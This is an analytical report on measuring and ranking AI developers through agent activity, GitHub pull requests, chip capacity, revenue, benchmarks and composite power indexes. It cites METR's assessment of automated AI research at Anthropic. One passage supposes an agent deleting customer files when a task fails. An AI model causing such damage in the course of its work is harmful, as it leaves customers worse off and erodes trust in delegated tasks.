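Another Anthropic study measured how long Claude Code works without human input. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has stayed fairly stable, according to The Decoder. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

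METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is longer than the running times above, but it measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model runs, as Anthropic points out in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain. METR also tests models without human interaction, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

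The same study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, found that Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If each intervention ends one turn and begins another, the average session went from 6.4 turns to 4.3. For the same number of sessions, a count of turns would have fallen by about a third even though the agent was becoming more useful. Anthropic's staff may be better at directing Claude than most customers are, so the improvement elsewhere could have been smaller.

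A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 1.7 sessions per person. Anthropic also says that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so the sample must contain only a small fraction of their sessions.

Anthropic publishes a breakdown of tool calls on its public API by type of work. Software engineering accounts for about half, and fields such as customer service, sales and finance for a few percentage points each, according to TechRadar. Coding's share of tool calls may be larger than its share of tasks, because an agent fixing a bug might open files and run tests dozens of times, while one answering a customer might look up a single order.

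OpenAI's most detailed figures cover its own research staff. The company uses an AI agent to classify how each task turned out, and groups tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, users intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

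OpenAI leaves tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate, which could change the result considerably. Suppose the classifier finds 50 successes, 20 failures and 30 unclear cases among 100 tasks. The published success rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how many of the unclear tasks succeeded.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

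Public code is one of the few places where outsiders can count agents' work without help from AI developers. Programmers often share code on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers then merge the change into their code or reject it.

The main collection of agents' pull requests is the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes its first release, which contained more than 456,000 pull requests. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a later version with 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 projects. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Cognition's Devin.

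Most detailed studies use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from projects that at least 100 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) gives the number of pull requests from each agent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) narrows the set to 7,156 and calculates how often maintainers accepted each agent's work.

| Agent | Pull requests in the smaller set | Left after filtering | Acceptance rate after filtering |
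|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,252 | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 139 | 71.9% |

The ranking of agents by number of pull requests depends on the counting method. Codex has 65% of the pull requests before filtering, but the filter removes 91% of Codex's, which puts Devin first. Devin's total also reflects a much longer period, with 32 weeks of activity in the filtered data compared with 11 for Copilot. Per active week, Copilot leads with about 200 pull requests, followed by Codex with 167 and Devin with 70.

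Acceptance rates are also uncertain. Claude Code's rate is based on only 139 pull requests, so its margin of error is about ±7.5 percentage points, too wide to rank it against Codex, Cursor or Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 45% for Copilot, 23 points lower than in the other study. The two studies may treat undecided pull requests differently. For example, if maintainers had merged 45 of every 100 pull requests, rejected 21 and left 34 undecided, the acceptance rate would be 45% of all pull requests but 68% of those with a decision.

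Acceptance rates also depend on the type of work. Maintainers accepted changes to documentation and build settings more often than new features and bug fixes. An agent that mostly corrected documentation could therefore have a high acceptance rate without being good at programming. *The Rise of AI Teammates* found that maintainers were significantly less likely to merge agents' pull requests than people's, especially when the work required complex reasoning.

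Unlabelled work is a bigger problem for comparing developers. AIDev identified agents' work from the names of automated accounts, labels added by the agents' platforms, and information stored with the code. Copilot takes an assigned problem and opens the pull request itself, so its work is easy to find. Programmers usually run Claude Code from their own computers, and if they submit the result under their own names without a label, the dataset counts it as human work. This probably explains part of Claude Code's low share, 1.4% of the smaller set. By February 2026, programmers were paying for Claude Code at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, which suggests it was used more widely than that share implies.

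The data don't include companies' private code or anything agents do outside programming. Agents also can't always be matched to a single model developer, since Copilot users can choose between several companies' models. The filtered data end in August 2025, and agent activity on GitHub has grown a lot since then. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with any agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

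### How many agents the chips could run

Capacity estimates avoid the labelling problem because they start from hardware instead of finished work. Li calculated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*, 18 November 2026). Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so an average unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Bogaart and colleagues explain that newer chips often improve at running models by much more than their calculation speed suggests. Two companies with a million H100e each could therefore run different numbers of agents.

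The number of agents a chip can run also depends on the length of their inputs, because longer inputs take up more of the chip's memory. A capacity estimate that assumes short inputs will therefore be too high for agents that work through large amounts of code. To estimate the world's capacity, Sevilla assumed 8,000 tokens of input for an ordinary request and either 25,000 or 128,000 for an agent's request, with 1,000 tokens of output in each case.

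To estimate future capacity, Li and Bye calculated the number of AI chips from the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Those chips could run about 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once.

A figure like this is an upper limit on the work done, and customers may not want that much. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, developers would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either revenue will grow faster, prices will fall, or much of the capacity will be used for something other than serving customers.

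None of these estimates breaks down the world's agent capacity by developer. That would require knowing which chips each developer uses, how large its models are and how much computing power it reserves for research.

### From tokens to tasks

Another approach starts with the tokens a developer serves, though the totals that developers announce rarely separate agents from other uses. Suppose a developer serves 10 trillion agent tokens a day, and an average task takes 2 million. The number of tasks is then

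10 trillion / 2 million = 5 million a day

Ten trillion tokens would cover 20 million tasks at 0.5 million tokens each, but only 1.25 million tasks at 8 million tokens each. An outsider who knew only the token total could therefore narrow the number of tasks only to a sixteenfold range. One developer's token total would have to be more than 16 times another's before the outsider could be sure which one attempted more tasks.

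One published case suggests that this range is realistic. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, ran 100 copies of Codex for 30 days. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per agent task. If each turn is one request, Steinberger's agents used 1.6 million to 7.9 million tokens per task and attempted 76,000 to 380,000 tasks in the month.

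The agents reviewed code, looked for security problems, wrote fixes and attended meetings. It is hard to say how many tasks an hour-long meeting should count as, or what success would mean for an agent attending one.

Attempts also have to succeed, and the results have to be worth something. If *T* is the number of tokens, *k* the tokens per task, *s* the success rate and *v* the value of a successful task, then

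value of the work = (*T* / *k*) × *s* × *v*

The next table applies this to three imaginary developers that each serve 10 trillion agent tokens a day. All the numbers are invented, but success rates fall as tasks get longer, in line with Anthropic's findings.

| | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 0.5 million | 2 million | 8 million |
| Tasks attempted per day | 20 million | 5 million | 1.25 million |
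| Success rate | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Tasks completed per day | 16 million | 3 million | 0.5 million |
| Value of each completed task | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| Value of the day's work | $16 million | $30 million | $50 million |

The developer with the fewest completed tasks produces the most value. The formula also counts a failed task as zero value, but a failure can leave the customer worse off, for example when an agent deletes their files. If each failed long task cost the customer $50 to fix, the 750,000 failures would cost $37.5 million a day and reduce the third developer's value to $12.5 million, the lowest of the three.

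Value is even harder to observe than success. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time it saved them. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For instance, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. Counting those days as time saved would exaggerate the benefit if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI.

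The price of the tokens can't substitute for *v*, because the same work could cost more than four times as much in a faster processing mode. Steinberger's agents cost $1.3 million for the month, or about $13,000 each, but turning off the faster mode would have cut this to about $3,000 each, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*.

### Consumer agents

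Companies publish sign-ups for consumer agents. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's personal agent, Muse, in about six weeks.

This shows that Meta can get an agent to many people quickly, but it gives almost no indication of how much work the agent does. Muse would handle a million tasks a day if one in ten account holders gave it one task daily, and 50 million if half of them gave it ten.

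Agents that buy things for people can also shift spending from one shop to another. Measuring this influence would require data on what the agents chose and whether users accepted those choices. Sign-up counts don't include that information.

### Agents inside the companies that build them

Developers also run agents on their own research, sometimes using models they have not released. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, valued at API prices. That daily amount is about what the median firm that pays for AI through Ramp spends on it per employee in three years. Researchers in the top tenth by agent use each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers, and its figures cover most of the group's agent use.

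Agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. At eight hours per workday, that is 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total hours were lower than the people's.

The value of this use has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the doubling can't continue for long. Willison (2026) noticed a sharp jump in late July and guessed that OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the increase could reflect a higher price per token instead of more work. The $600 is also more than OpenAI pays, assuming its API prices include a profit.

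OpenAI offers some evidence that the agents' work is useful. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of its main technical-support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may account for only part of the increase. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

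Safety restrictions can limit internal use of one model without reducing overall research much. After OpenAI found signs in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it allowed work on the model only in more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop.

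Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled how much research each person gets done. He assumes that the code is no worse and no more verbose than before, which is uncertain when agents write so much of it. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

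METR staff have since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, examining its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how quickly the company's models are improving, which avoids the problem of counting agents' tasks.

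METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

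Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The 80% is a judgement by people who had seen the internal evidence, and METR considers it very uncertain.

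The acceleration would have been harder to see from public data alone, so a ranking of released models can miss a change in how fast a developer is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models could also be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

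Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which of them depended on redacted material, and list important evidence it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

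METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The company and its reviewer could reach different conclusions about how much Anthropic's agents were contributing, even though both had far more information than outsiders have.

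## How developers rank on each measure, and whether the measures can be combined

The table compares developers using the main figures available to outsiders, which come from different dates and leave many gaps. Rows marked "lab" cover only the AI division (Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI), while rows marked "company" cover all of Google, Meta or SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such split. A dash means no comparable figure exists.

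| Measure and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | SpaceX | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab: best model on the Intelligence Index, November 2026 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | Below 3rd | Below 3rd | Below 3rd |
| Lab: chips used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.62 | – |
| Company: chips owned, December 2025 (million H100e) | Very few | Very few | 4.98 | 2.31 | 1.4 (2026) | About 1 for all Chinese companies |
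| Company: computing contracts, 2026 | $730 billion | $672 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Company: customers' API tokens per minute | 15 billion (March 2026) | – | 16 billion (spring 2026) | – | – | – |
| Company: tokens in all products per month, May 2026 | – | – | 3.2 quadrillion | – | – | – |
| Lab: share of tokens on Vercel, April 2026 | 13% | 26% | 38% | – | 10% | – |
| Lab: share of spending on Vercel, April 2026 | 12% | 61% | 21% | – | – | – |
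| Company: AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | – | – | – | Six firms: about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic combined (October 2026) |
| Lab: share of US firms on Ramp that pay it, October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | – | – | 6.3% | 0.3% for DeepSeek (September) |
| Company: ceiling of Pentagon contract, 2025 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | – | $200 million | – |
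| Lab: agents' pull requests in AIDev's smaller set, to August 2025 | 21,799 | 459 | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic leads on benchmarks, revenue, paying firms and spending on Vercel. OpenAI leads on chips used, contracts and agents' pull requests, though its lead in pull requests mostly reflects how easy each agent's work was to identify for AIDev. Google leads on chips owned and on tokens. Meta has a figure in only three of the table's twelve rows, so its position is hard to judge from the table.

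### Why the rankings disagree

Google has no revenue figure because its accounts don't report AI income separately. Its cloud revenue isn't a substitute, because it includes rent from companies such as Anthropic, which run competing models on Google's chips. Treating the missing figure as zero would rank Google below every developer with any sales, while using its total revenue would rank it far above Anthropic, mostly because of search advertising.

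Google's lead in chips disappears if the ranking covers only DeepMind, which probably uses slightly fewer than OpenAI.

Anthropic's rise is harder to explain. At the end of 2025 it had about 68% of OpenAI's computing power and 43% of OpenAI's revenue run rate, so it earned less per chip. According to Epoch AI, its run rate then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Even if Anthropic had added a third more chips in those three months, its run rate per H100e would have risen from about $7,600 to $19,000. OpenAI's was about $12,000 at the end of 2025.

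Anthropic's revenue lead probably has several causes. Its customers pay more per token, at least on Vercel, and it needs few of its chips to serve nonpaying users, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion of them. Anthropic may also have put idle chips to use or moved some from research to serving customers. It books the full price of cloud sales, which makes the lead look larger but doesn't account for it.

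Chinese developers' models are widely used, but the developers have little revenue and few chips. The evidence for wide use is indirect because the table has no token total for any of these developers. It comes mainly from downloads and from the token shares of open-weight models on routing services. These models can process a lot of text even though their developers have few chips, because other companies often run the models on their own hardware.

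Chinese developers' revenue is low partly because of how they sell. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes developers attracting users with free or cheap access and earning money from cloud platforms, project contracts and sales of computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, which would be about $11 billion a year at those two companies' third-quarter rate. If most of that money goes to larger companies that also sell cloud services or advertising, the estimate is compatible with You and Bye's finding that each dedicated Chinese lab had a run rate below $1 billion.

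The gap in capability is much smaller than the tenfold gap in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models.

### Calculating a rank correlation

A rank correlation summarises how closely two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* developers, with *d* as the difference between a developer's two ranks,

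ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

The two rankings should use the same date because benchmark leads often last only a few months. The latest full set of computing-power estimates is for December 2025, so the benchmark ranking should cover the models available then. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder. The calculation assumes that SpaceXAI's Grok 4 came next and Meta's Llama 4 last.

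| Developer | Benchmark rank | Computing-power rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Five developers are too few to rule out chance, even when the agreement looks this strong. Five names can appear in 120 orders, all equally likely if benchmark rank has nothing to do with computing power. One order matches the computing-power ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the chance of getting either is 2 in 120, or 1.7%. Four more orders differ from a perfect match by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a ρ of 0.9, and another four are equally close to a perfect reversal. The chance of a result at least that extreme is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. For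 a ρ of 0.8 it is 13.3%. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would therefore meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The ρ of 0.8 also depends on small differences in score. Each of the top three models scored only one point more than the next. If Anthropic had come first, DeepMind second and OpenAI third, ρ would have been 0.5. Epoch AI's index gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158, so it can't reliably rank models this close together either. The computing-power ranks are also uncertain, especially for OpenAI and DeepMind.

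With seven developers, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.79 would be statistically significant. But adding two small companies with few chips and weak models would raise the correlation mainly because small companies differ from large ones. It would add little evidence on whether extra chips give OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic.

### Combining the measures into one score

Political scientists have long tried to reduce the power of countries to a single number. Their best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on international conflict. CINC uses six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. It takes a country's share of the world total for each and averages the six shares. If *x*ₖ is the country's amount of indicator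 *k* and *X*ₖ is the world total,

CINC = (*x*₁/*X*₁ + *x*₂/*X*₂ + … + *x*₆/*X*₆) / 6

The same method works for AI developers. Chips used, tokens on Vercel and spending on Vercel all cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the dates of the data are only four months apart. The next table shows each developer's share of the three developers' total on each measure, then combines the shares using two sets of weights.

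| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips used | 38.6% | 26.4% | 35.0% |
| Share of tokens on Vercel | 16.9% | 33.8% | 49.4% |
| Share of spending on Vercel | 12.8% | 64.9% | 22.3% |
| **Score with equal weights** | 22.7 | **41.7** | 35.6 |
| **Score with 50% on chips, 40% on tokens, 10% on spending** | 27.3 | 33.2 | **39.5** |

Anthropic ranks first when the measures have equal weights, and Google DeepMind ranks first when chips and tokens count for more. If chips and tokens are weighted equally, the lead passes from Anthropic to Google DeepMind when spending falls below about 22% of the total weight. The data can't determine whether spending should get 15% or 30%. It might be reasonable to put most of the weight on chips to measure what a developer could do in an emergency, or to favor spending to measure the value of its present work.

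The choice of indicators can matter even more than the weights. OpenAI scores badly because two of the three indicators come from Vercel, whose logs leave out ChatGPT. If the two Vercel indicators were weighted equally, chips would need about 86% of the total weight for OpenAI to come first. Adding weekly users as an indicator would change the index a lot. The indicators also overlap. Spending is tokens multiplied by price, so a developer with many tokens gets credit for them twice. CINC has the same flaw because it counts city residents in both of its population figures.

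An index can also become outdated. Steel was a good sign of industrial and military strength in 1900 but is a much poorer one now, and CINC's emphasis on steel and population helps put China above the United States. RAND's *Measuring National Power*, written to help intelligence agencies assess potential rivals, warned that visible military indicators can be incomplete and perhaps misleading. Simpler indexes don't remove the problem. *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024) compares CINC with a measure that uses only economic and military capability, and notes that different methods can give significantly different results. An AI index built around H100-equivalents could become outdated within a few years if memory began to limit models more than calculation speed does.

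When Epoch AI combines benchmarks, it estimates the weights from the data instead of choosing them by hand. This works because there are many models to compare, and a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. A power index would cover only a handful of developers, and its measures often rank them differently. Weights fitted to five developers might change completely if one developer were replaced.

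### Subtracting costs

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that indexes such as CINC overstate the power of poor, populous countries because they count resources without subtracting what it costs to maintain them. A country with a billion people has many potential soldiers and workers, but it must also feed, police and protect them. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's book on American power, describes his approach as a balance sheet, with assets on one side and liabilities on the other. Because many of the costs are hard to measure directly, he approximates net power by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person:

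net power ≈ GDP × (GDP / population)

Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion, but one has 10 million people and the other has 100 million. They would tie in a ranking by GDP. Beckley's measure gives ten times the score to the smaller country, which needs far less of its output to support its population. The measure helps explain why Britain could defeat China in the First Opium War, which began in 1839, even though China had the larger economy.

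For AI developers, a rough equivalent would multiply revenue by revenue per dollar of cost. In the third quarter of 2026, operating costs were $17.5 billion at Anthropic and about $20.9 billion at OpenAI.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.7 |
| Revenue per dollar of cost | $0.97 | $0.48 | 2.0 |
| Revenue × revenue per dollar of cost | 16.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

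Subtracting costs therefore doubles Anthropic's lead. The two companies measure costs slightly differently, but not enough to change the order.

It is hard to decide which costs count as a drain. Much of a developer's spending goes into research, and a developer that stopped all research would get a better net score until its models fell behind. Epoch AI cites an optimistic Anthropic projection from December 2025 of a $5.2 billion loss for the year, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A net measure would have rated the company as weak just before its run rate more than tripled. The costs most like Beckley's are those a developer must pay just to keep what it has, such as the cost of serving existing customers or of chips under a take-or-pay contract.

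### Testing an index against outcomes

Beckley also proposed choosing between measures by testing how well each one predicted the winners of past international disputes and wars. His net measure did better than gross ones. Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) debated how to measure power in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*. Still, the test is a better basis for choosing weights than intuition.

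Testing an AI power index the same way would require contests that developers clearly win or lose, with results that aren't already part of the index. For example, counting the contracts each developer wins can't test revenue, because contracts produce revenue. A powerful developer should be able to raise prices without losing customers, hire people who have offers from competitors, get chips when they are scarce, and refuse a large customer's demands without much harm to itself, so these abilities would be better tests.

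A few such contests have already happened. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reports that Anthropic began charging its heaviest business users more when demand strained its capacity. Its revenue kept growing quickly, which suggests that many customers valued Claude enough to accept the terms. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor but later withdrew the decision. OpenAI seems to have lost that contest, although it may have gained something in return. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to score because the company kept its restrictions but lost its military business, and it won in one court but lost in another.

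To test an index, researchers would calculate it on a fixed date, list every qualifying contest in the following year, and count how often the higher-ranked developer won. They would have to agree on the list before looking at the results, or they could include only contests that suited their index. An index that picked 7 winners out of 10 would prove little, because coin tosses would do at least that well 17% of the time. With 21 right out of 30, the chance falls to about 2%. The index would also need to beat a simple rule such as "the developer with more revenue wins". Researchers would have far less data than scholars of war, who can use two centuries of disputes, because frontier developers have competed for large numbers of paying customers only since about 2023.

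### The case for revenue

Until someone runs such a test, the choice between measures depends on argument and on which figures tend to move first. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is AI's most important number, You and Bye argue, because it shows how useful models are in the real world. The two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Revenue also helps determine future resources, because it pays for more computing power, which helps produce better AI, which brings in more revenue.

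Anthropic's accounts show part of this cycle. The table gives its revenue and its approximate spending on computing, with growth from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth | Computing cost | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | – | $3.0 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3× | $3.4 billion | 1.1× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4× | $5.5 billion | 1.7× |
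| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5× | $9.9 billion | 1.8× |

Revenue took off a quarter before spending on computing did. Someone watching only Anthropic's computing costs in early 2026 would have missed the change.

OpenAI's experience late in the year suggests that weak sales can also limit resources. Its run rate stopped growing after September. The company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Huxiu. Forlini suggests that slower growth may be one reason OpenAI had difficulty raising the money.

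But present revenue is only loosely linked to future computing power, because investors can pay for chips years before customers do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. A more basic problem, as the comparison table shows, is that revenue can rank only two of the five American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it leaves out Google, it can't show which developer is most powerful overall, however well it tracks the contest between those two.

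### The case for computing power

Axios calls computing capacity "the currency of the AI race" and expects it to decide who wins. Developers need chips both to serve customers and to train new models. A developer with spare chips can use them to provide faster service, lower its prices, do more research or run more agents, but it can't directly exchange a good benchmark score for chips. OpenAI made a similar argument when it told investors that its computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic.

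A shortage of computing power strengthens this case. Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this would not buy enough computing power to meet demand. If the shortage continues, the developer with the most chips will be able to accept customers that its competitors have to turn away.

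So far, more computing power has not consistently led to more revenue or better models. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic matched OpenAI's revenue run rate three months later. Meta's lab had nearly as many chips as Anthropic but no model among the top three and no separately reported AI revenue. SpaceX earned a great deal of money by renting part of its computing capacity to Anthropic, but the deal also helped a competing lab serve more customers.

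Having more chips did not necessarily make a developer more attractive to investors. Axios reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened by April 2026, partly because the company was spending so heavily on computing while Anthropic had shown more restraint.

Later in the year, though, computing power began to hold Anthropic back. Rijo reports that expensive capacity the company bought at short notice helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Growth slowed at the same time, although price cuts and tougher competition may also have contributed.

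Computing power therefore seems to matter little while a developer has enough chips to serve its customers, but a great deal once it runs out. The effect on research may take longer to appear. Chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have helped it train GPT-6 Astra, which took the lead on Epoch AI's index the following September. Comparing revenue and chips in the same quarter would miss an effect delayed by about nine months.

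### The case for capability

Another view is that customers, money and chips go to the developer with the best model. Anthropic appears to hold a strong version of this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if this fails. If models can speed up research as much as the company hopes, even a small lead in capability could grow, and today's customers and contracts would matter much less.

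Anthropic's quarterly figures fit this view well. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its revenue rose sharply in the next quarter, and its spending on computing rose the quarter after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September and sold well. GPT-6.2 followed in November to poor reviews, and its share of API spending was 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to Huxiu.

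Those examples fit less well if capability means an overall benchmark score. GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, but its release had no visible effect on OpenAI's revenue. Opus 4.5 was a point behind GPT-5.2 on the Intelligence Index when Anthropic's sales began to grow rapidly. Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind set every record from September 2024 through April 2025 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, yet Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold during 2025.

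Overall scores may measure the wrong abilities for predicting revenue. Much of the money comes from programmers, and Anthropic's models have often been strong at software engineering even when they trailed overall, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in Lee's comparison with GPT-6 Astra. If so, revenue does follow capability, but only in work that many customers will pay for.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't be disproved if someone picks the relevant ability only after seeing which model sold well, because capability will then always appear to have led. A fair test would choose an index in advance, such as the one for software engineering, and check whether its leader changes before the revenue leader does.

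The order of events at Anthropic in 2026 favours the capability view over the other two, at least in the short run. A better coding agent came first, then revenue, then more computing power. But this is one company in one unusual year, and the sequence depended on other companies having chips to rent. In a tighter market, Anthropic might have had an excellent model but been unable to serve the customers who wanted it. Google could provide another test of the capability view. Its Gemini 4 Neon has been well received and is gaining share on OpenRouter, according to Forlini, and Google already has the chips to serve many more customers if they want it.
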